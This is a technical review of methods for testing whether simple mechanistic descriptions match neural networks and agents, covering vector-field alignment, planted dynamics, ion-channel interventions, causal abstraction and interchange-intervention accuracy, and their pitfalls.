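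A low CSA distance means at least one of the permitted relabellings nearly works for the chosen measurements. A high distance means none of them does, but that may only be because the family of permitted relabellings is too small. The choice of family also determines whether the method can detect a wrong leak. If the family includes curves like x|x|, systems with different decay rates can match, whereas they would not match if only straight-line relabellings were allowed. Too flexible a family is a more general problem that also affects causal tests.

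### Aligning a network with a template

Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, search for the relabelling itself. Their method, DFORM, works with the equations dx/dt = f(x) and dy/dt = g(y) without linear approximation. The relabelling φ is a linear transformation followed by a smooth deformation, which a small neural network controls.

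At a state x, the first system moves in the direction f(x). In the new coordinates this becomes a = (∂φ/∂x) f(x), while the second system moves in the direction b = g(φ(x)). The loss is

(1/n) |a/|a| − b/|b||² = (2/n)(1 − cos(angle between a and b))

where n is the number of dimensions. DFORM averages this over sampled states, does the same for the inverse relabelling, and minimises the sum by gradient descent. The final score is the smaller of the two average cosines, so 1 means that the flows point the same way at every sampled state. Dividing by |a| and |b| removes the speeds, and DFORM therefore tests orbital equivalence by default. Leaving out this division makes it sensitive to speed.

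Chen and colleagues applied linear and orthogonal transformations to random recurrent networks of 16 to 128 units, then used only the linear part of DFORM to align each network with its transformed version. The best of five runs recovered the fixed points almost perfectly for orthogonal transformations, and usually with a cosine similarity above 0.9 for the other linear transformations. Some of the other runs matched the dynamics near the origin but misplaced the remaining fixed points. For two oscillators with differently shaped cycles, the deformation raised the alignment from 0.904 to 0.971.

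A network and a short description differ in dimension, so they cannot be orbitally equivalent. DFORM handles this by treating the description as a template with m variables and comparing only the first m coordinates of the relabelled network. If the match is perfect, the network's equations split into

dy/dt = g(y), dz/dt = k(y, z)

where y contains the template's variables and z contains everything else. The variables y then evolve without any influence from z, which is close to what the earlier condition requires of a description. DFORM can also look for a surface inside the network's state space on which the activity follows the template. This is a weaker requirement because it says nothing about states away from the surface.

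*DFORM* tested this method by hiding a two-variable system among 16 unrelated variables and mixing all 18 with a random rotation. In one test, the method found the hidden system's fixed points. In another, it found a cycle that attracts activity along some directions and repels it along others. Simulating the network forwards or backwards would not reveal such a cycle.

The team then compared a two-variable oscillator with 30 models of the resting brain, each with 100 units and fitted to one person's functional MRI recordings. Models with a stable cycle generally scored above about 0.8, and most of the others scored below. But 0.8 is not an established cut-off, because some models without a stable cycle also scored highly and the team found the boundary using the same 30 models.

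In another experiment, a network with a line of fixed points scored as quite similar both to networks with one fixed point and to networks with several. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable because these systems can behave alike, but it is a drawback for anyone who needs to know whether an agent holds its total exactly or lets it fade.

A template can also match the wrong variable. In the two-unit network described earlier, the sum of the activations (the running total) and their difference both decay to zero without input, so a one-variable template that decays to zero matches either perfectly if the comparison ignores speed. Even when two systems match exactly, several relabellings can work equally well, and DFORM often found one very different from the transformation the team had used. The learned map is therefore weak evidence about which activations represent which variable.

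A high DFORM score shows that the template's paths match the network's in the sampled region. A low score means that the search found no good match, possibly because the optimiser failed. Even a high score doesn't show that the template's variables determine the agent's actions.

| Method | Inputs | Surplus dimensions | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Ignores them | Keeps the directions with the most variance | About 300 neurons |
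| InputDSA | Estimates their effect, assuming it is additive | Fits a limited number of directions | 1,000 dimensions, two observed |
| CSA | Has no term for them | Needs a one-to-one relabelling | One variable |
| DFORM | Allows constant inputs, or inputs constant for a stretch | Compares only the template's coordinates | 128 dimensions, or 100 when matching a template |

The agent that adds up hints receives a new input at every step, which DFORM can't yet handle. Holding the hint constant would make the comparison possible but would not test how the agent responds to changing evidence.

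*Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (2026) handles surplus dimensions differently, by training an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) together with a small model of how the compressed state changes over time. The result is an approximate semiconjugacy, in one case from 64 dimensions to between one and three. This method finds a small system instead of testing a proposed one, so the researcher would still have to compare the two.

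### Networks with planted dynamics

Before applying any of these methods to an agent, a researcher can try them on a network whose dynamics they already know. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, show how to build one. They restrict the connections so that activity that starts on a flat surface, u = Γy + b, stays there. Here u lists the states of all the neurons, y contains the few planted variables, Γ spreads them across the network and b is an offset. Apart from noise, the planted variables follow

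dy/dt = −y + W tanh(Γy + b) + c

The right side, apart from −y, is an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer, which can approximate any continuous function. Training adjusts Γ, b, W and c until the equation matches the chosen one. Training doesn't require simulating the system, so the gradients can't explode over time. A separate term in the loss gives the planted variables the desired amount of noise.

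The team built an oscillator into a network of 64 neurons and two chaotic systems, Lorenz and Dadras, into networks of 512 and 1,024. They also trained a 256-neuron network whose inputs switch it between four stable states. They made these networks to study memory, but the networks could also serve as positive controls, because the researcher knows both the equations and the map from activity to variables and can check whether a method recovers them.

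These networks are easier cases than most trained agents. The planted variables lie on a flat surface, and activity away from it dies out, whereas an agent may use curved surfaces and do other computations at the same time. A method that fails on a planted network is unlikely to work on an agent, but success on a planted network is weaker evidence that the method will work on an agent. Mixing in unrelated activity, as Chen and colleagues did, would make the control more realistic.

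Negative controls, in which the two networks are known to differ, are just as important. Qian and Pehlevan's penalised networks, which solve the three-input memory task with oscillations instead of stable fixed points, would test whether a method can distinguish two mechanisms for the same task. For the accumulator, a researcher could build two otherwise similar networks with decay factors of 0.951 and 0.97. DFORM's default score should be the same for both, so it could not support a claim about the agent's leak. To support such a claim, a method would have to separate these networks by more than it separates two networks with the same decay factor.

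## Testing the described mechanism by intervention

A description can match an agent's activity in every recorded episode and still be wrong about what causes its actions, as with the transformer that re-adds the hints at each step. To find out whether a variable matters, a researcher has to change it and see whether the system responds as the description predicts. Physiologists test neuron models this way by removing or adding ion channels.

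### Blocking and adding channels

Morris, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Single shot detection of alterations across multiple ionic currents*, recorded neurons from the rodent hippocampus before and after applying a drug that blocks one kind of channel, injecting the same irregular current both times. They used data assimilation to fit a Hodgkin-Huxley-type model with 67 parameters separately to 15 to 19 overlapping 800 ms stretches of each recording. They then used the fitted models to calculate how much charge each kind of channel passes during a spike.

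The fits identified the blocked channel for all four drugs. Apamin, which blocks the SK potassium channel, lowered the median estimate of the SK charge from 1.66 nanocoulombs per square centimetre to zero, and no other channel changed significantly. Iberiotoxin, which blocks the BK potassium channel, lowered the estimated BK charge by 12 percent. The estimated leak also rose by 46 percent on average. Morris and colleagues think the drug probably caused this by making the membrane less permeable to potassium, but an error elsewhere in the model could also have appeared as extra leak.

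The comparison used currents because their estimates were about three times as precise as those of the parameters. Adding noise to simulated data left six combinations of the 67 parameters uncertain by about 100 percent. Errors in the parameters of a single channel tend to offset one another, so the channel's estimated current can be accurate even when its estimated parameters are not.

The team refitted the model after each drug, so the experiment shows that refitting can detect a blocked channel, but not that the model can predict the effect of blocking one. *An in silico and in vitro human neuronal network model* describes a test of prediction. The researchers gave cultured human neurons a drug that blocks one kind of potassium channel, halved the matching conductance in their model, and changed nothing else. Bursts of activity became longer in both the cultures and the model, while two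 other measures hardly changed in either. The researchers didn't measure how much the drug blocked before choosing to halve the conductance, so they mainly tested the direction of the effect. Blocking one type of receptor shortened the bursts in both. Blocking all the sodium channels silenced both networks, as almost any model of a spiking neuron would predict.

A dynamic clamp adds a channel instead of removing one. A computer reads the cell's voltage, updates the gates of an imaginary channel, and injects the current that the channel would pass:

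I = g m³h (E_Na − V)

A dynamic clamp measures a cell's voltage, computes the current that the model's sodium channels would pass, and injects that current. It repeats this thousands of times per second, so the cell behaves as if it had extra sodium channels near the electrode. *Resurgent Na+ Current Offers Noise Modulation in Bursting Neurons* reports that blocking a sensory neuron's sodium channels with a toxin stopped it from firing, and that injecting the model's sodium current restored its bursts. The researchers adjusted three conductances to restore the bursts, so the result shows that a current of this form is sufficient for bursting but does not test specific conductance values. The values that work best can also vary between cells. In *Complex excitability and "flipping" of granule cells*, the best added sodium conductance was 50 nS in ten of 17 cells, but 10 or 100 nS in six others.

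An intervention is useful only if the competing models predict different results. The earlier cell has a 10 nS leak split between two channels in unknown proportions. If a dynamic clamp adds another 10 nS of leak, the voltage will settle at 5 mV whatever the proportions, so a correct prediction would not help to determine them, but blocking one of the channels would.

### Swapping activations

In a trained network, the researcher can change any activation directly. The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction, which defines when a short description captures a larger system's causes and effects. Write L for the network, H for the description, x for the input, i for a change to the network's activations, and τ for the translation from the network's states to the description's. The description is a causal abstraction of the network if

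τ(L(x; i)) = H(τ(x); τ(i))

for every input and every change that has a counterpart in the description. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the description. The earlier condition on a description covered only states that the agent reaches by itself, while this one also covers states that a researcher creates.

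*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, therefore assigns each variable its own part of the network.

Researchers usually test a described mechanism with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy part of the activation from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue. They then make the corresponding swap in the description. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of swaps after which the network and the description give the same output.

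Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1:

h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If the researcher is right, copying h₁ from the source run into the base run should change the answer to yes. But h₁ is 0.60 in the source run and h₂ is 0.94 in the base run. Their sum is 1.54, so the network still answers no.

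The description is correct, but the researcher changed the wrong part of the network. The weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes them. The combination 0.94 h₁ + 0.34 h₂ recovers x₁ exactly. Copying its value from the source while leaving the perpendicular combination unchanged gives the predicted answer.

### Learning where a variable is

Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, finds such combinations by gradient descent. For a variable stored along one direction w of length 1, the swap is

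h_new = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base) w

The loss is −log P(y), where y is the action the description predicts after the same swap and P(y) is the probability the network assigns to it. Gradient descent adjusts only the direction w, or a rotation of the whole activation if there are several variables, while the network and the description stay fixed. The earlier fit to activations found the direction that best followed the running total, whereas this one finds the direction along which a change best produces the predicted action.

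One test used a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs true when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. In the described mechanism, the network first checks each pair and then compares the results. With 16 units per layer and 8 directions per variable, the best IIA in the first layer was 1.00, where guessing would give 0.50. The best search over groups of individual units reached 0.60. In the second and third layers, the learned alignment reached only 0.57 and 0.50. Another description, in which the network stores the first object and does everything else in one step, scored close to 0.50 in every layer. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the training interventions, so they are somewhat inflated.

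A perfect IIA doesn't prove that a network stores the proposed variable. Geiger and colleagues also studied a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second reached an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth layer. But within the directions assigned to that variable, they could separate out the identities of the two words with an IIA of up to 0.98. The model was apparently storing both words there rather than the relation between them. The same check on the object-matching network scored about 0.51, so that network seemed to store whether the objects matched.

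Later methods reduce what the researcher has to specify. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version that also learns how many directions a variable needs, and applies it to the language model Alpaca. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that IIA depends only on the description's output after a swap, not on how the description computes it. Their method therefore needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce. This is also a weakness of IIA, because two descriptions that compute their answers differently get the same score if they agree after every swap tested.

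### Setting the accumulator's total

The accumulator agent's total decays by a factor of 0.951 every 10 ms and triggers an action at 15, so the researcher can predict when the agent will act after a swap. The earlier, incorrect fit, with a decay factor of 0.97 and a threshold of 18.5, still correctly predicted that the untouched agent would act after 270 ms of steady evidence. If the researcher copies in a total of 14 from another episode and keeps the evidence at 1 per step, the correct description predicts an action after 40 ms and the incorrect one after 90 ms. With the swap, the researcher can therefore tell the two descriptions apart using only one strength of evidence.

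The researcher should also check how the total changes between the swap and the action. If they set it to 10 and give no further hints, it should fall to 6.1 after 100 ms, whereas with a decay factor of 0.97 it would fall to 7.4. In a transformer that adds up the hints again at each step, the total would instead return to the sum of the actual hints at the next step.

The researcher can also run the opposite swap, which is just as useful, by keeping the total and replacing everything else with activity from another episode. If only the total matters, this swap should not change when the agent acts.

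Scoring these tests step by step would make a bad description look good. An untouched agent that acts on the 27th step waits on the other 26, so a description in which it always waits would match it on 96 percent of steps. Comparing the predicted and actual times of action avoids this.

### When the map is too flexible

A rotation can only recombine activations, but a neural network used as the map can do calculations of its own. Suppose an agent stores its last five hints separately. A flexible map could add them and output the sum as one coordinate. When a researcher changed that coordinate, the inverse map could produce five stored hints that make the agent act as the description predicts. The test would succeed even though the agent never kept a running total.

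Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this. If the map can be any invertible function within each layer, and the swaps use values that real inputs produce, then any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as text strings are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
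- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition ensures that the activations identify the input, and the third ensures that some activations give the required answer. The map can therefore work like a lookup table. The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that gradient descent can find it from limited data.

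Sutter and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent could find such a map. They repeated the object-matching experiment with a map made from a ten-layer invertible network. With a rotation, the IIA of the two-comparison description again fell sharply in the third layer. With the flexible map, it was close to perfect in every layer, so IIA no longer showed where the network made the comparisons. The most complex map reached an IIA above 80 percent even on a network with random weights.

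The experiments also used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The description has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. But with the flexible map, the description matched randomly initialised models of every size with an IIA of 100 percent. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, while a rotation came close to perfect only once training was complete.

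Even the flexible map failed on the description that stores only the first of the four objects, leaving it near 50 percent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited size, since the activations appear to contain that first object's identity.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Philosophers had presumed that a causal requirement would solve this problem. The theorem suggests that this works only if one also limits the map.

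### Many explanations of one network

Restricting the map may still leave several descriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

They tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 ways to match them to the activations with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the units in those parts as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

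Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce it further.

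These tasks probably exaggerate the degeneracy. Apart from noise, XOR has only four inputs, so few swaps can expose a wrong description. The accumulator's total can take many values, each of which predicts a different time of action. But the problem is not limited to logic gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

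Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. If two descriptions predict the results of every intervention someone cares about, either will do. But if the goal is to know what an agent will do in unfamiliar conditions, the differences between them matter. Choosing the simpler description isn't a reliable solution, because one extra unit is a weak reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

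### Ways to make the test harder

The most direct way to address the problem with flexible maps is to restrict the map, which is why Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that results with rotations tracked the language model's progress during training more closely than results with flexible maps did, which is some evidence that rotations capture what the network has learned. But a rotation can miss a variable that the network stores in a curved form. Rotations also sometimes gave a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may have contributed part of the answer themselves. The relabellings that DFORM learns involve a similar trade-off.

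Another response is to test the map on held-out interventions. These need to differ in kind from the training interventions, because Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps worked on new examples similar to those used in training. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained only names absent from training. For the accumulator, a researcher could learn the direction from swaps early in an episode with totals below 8, then test it late in the episode with totals above 8.

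Comparing the result with untrained networks shows how much of the score comes from the map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish, turns this into a statistical test. The researcher applies the whole method to B randomised networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

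If none of 99 randomised networks matches the trained network's score, p is 0.01. If all 99 score 100 percent, as the untrained Pythia models did with the flexible map, p is 1 and even a perfect score from the trained network provides no evidence.

The random networks should be the same size as the trained one. Geiger and colleagues found that even a rotation could raise IIA above chance on a random network if its hidden layer was much larger than its input, because there was more random structure to search through. For a recurrent agent, scoring higher than random weights is also weak evidence for the described mechanism, since an untrained recurrent network already retains traces of recent inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests partly trained networks and networks trained on shuffled labels as controls.

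### Activity that never occurs naturally

A swap can combine values that never occur together. With steady evidence of 1 per step, the accumulator's total is 4.5 after 50 ms and does not reach 14 until 230 ms. If the hidden state also tracks elapsed time, putting a total of 14 into the state at 50 ms creates a combination that the agent has never encountered, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

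Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that it is hard to intervene on a network without producing unnatural activity. Suppose natural activity fills a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at 1.41r from the centre. They prove that repeatedly swapping individual coordinates between states eventually produces a state outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found unnatural activity when they tested three common intervention methods, including a version of distributed alignment search.

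Unnatural activity is harmless when it lies in a direction the next layer ignores, because it does not affect the output. It is dangerous when the intervention activates a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues built a small example with two classes, A and B, and three hidden units, the third of which is silent for every natural input. They took a class B state and added the average difference between the classes, a common steering method. The network switched its answer to A, but in one of the two class B cases, the third unit caused the switch while the two units that normally signal A stayed silent. A researcher who looked only at the answer would have wrongly concluded that the intervention used the normal mechanism.

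The effects can also remain hidden until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the same intervention produced A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others, although none of those contexts would have produced C without it.

Grant and colleagues made interventions produce less unnatural activity by training the alignment to keep each edited state close to the average of natural states with the same variable values. On synthetic data, this lowered a measure of the distance between edited and natural activity from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. Alignments that produced less unnatural activity also worked better on a new set of classes. However, an intervention that stays closer to natural activity can still activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move the activity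 and repeat them in different contexts.

A description should state the range it covers. The rule e_t = λ e_{t−1} + x_t has no upper limit, but tanh keeps every activation between −1 and 1, so a linear readout of a tanh network cannot follow an arbitrarily large total. A failure at 40 does not contradict a description that covers only totals up to 15, but if the stated range includes 40, the researcher should test it there. Blocking every sodium channel also puts a cell in an unnatural state, but the Hodgkin-Huxley equations cover that state.

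### Tests on agents

The maze experiment by Li and colleagues is one of the clearest recent intervention tests on a recurrent agent. They transplanted part of a settled agent's hidden state and randomised the rest. The randomisation probably created unnatural activity, but the agent still did well, so the rest of the state had little effect on this task. They ran the test on only one combination of task, network and training method, and it showed where the useful memory was without testing a rule for how that memory changes. A stricter test would be to transplant the state of an agent that had learned one maze into an agent in another, and predict the second agent's wrong turns.

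Researchers can intervene on a language-model agent's text or on its activations. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) changes the facts, memories and constraints given to an agent, then checks whether the agent's action changes when the decisive fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. The paper explicitly does not claim that this identifies an internal mechanism. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates an agent's belief about its environment from its preferences and from the mechanism that turns both into an action. It reports that editing an agent's written reasoning can strongly redirect the agent. This shows that the agent uses the text, but several internal mechanisms could use it in the same way.

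In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers intervened on a model's activations to strengthen the representation of an answer it had not chosen. The model's final decision moved towards that answer significantly more often than the 50 percent expected by chance. This supports a causal role for the representation, but the prediction covered only the direction of the change. The accumulator test is more demanding because it also requires predicting when the agent will act.

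Muratore and Mathis achieved much more precise control. Their edits made a language model give the requested answer in 94.8 percent of held-out cases, more often than copying activations from a real prompt into the same place did. But better control is not necessarily better evidence about the mechanism. An artificial value that moves the output more reliably than any natural value does may affect the output through a route that the model does not normally use.

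Such tests are harder to do on a transformer agent when the task is long. If a researcher changes a running total in one layer at one token, the cache may still hold the old total elsewhere, and the original hints are still in the context. If the change does not affect the agent's behavior, the agent may have recovered the old total from one of these sources. The researcher would have to change those too before concluding that the agent does not use the total.
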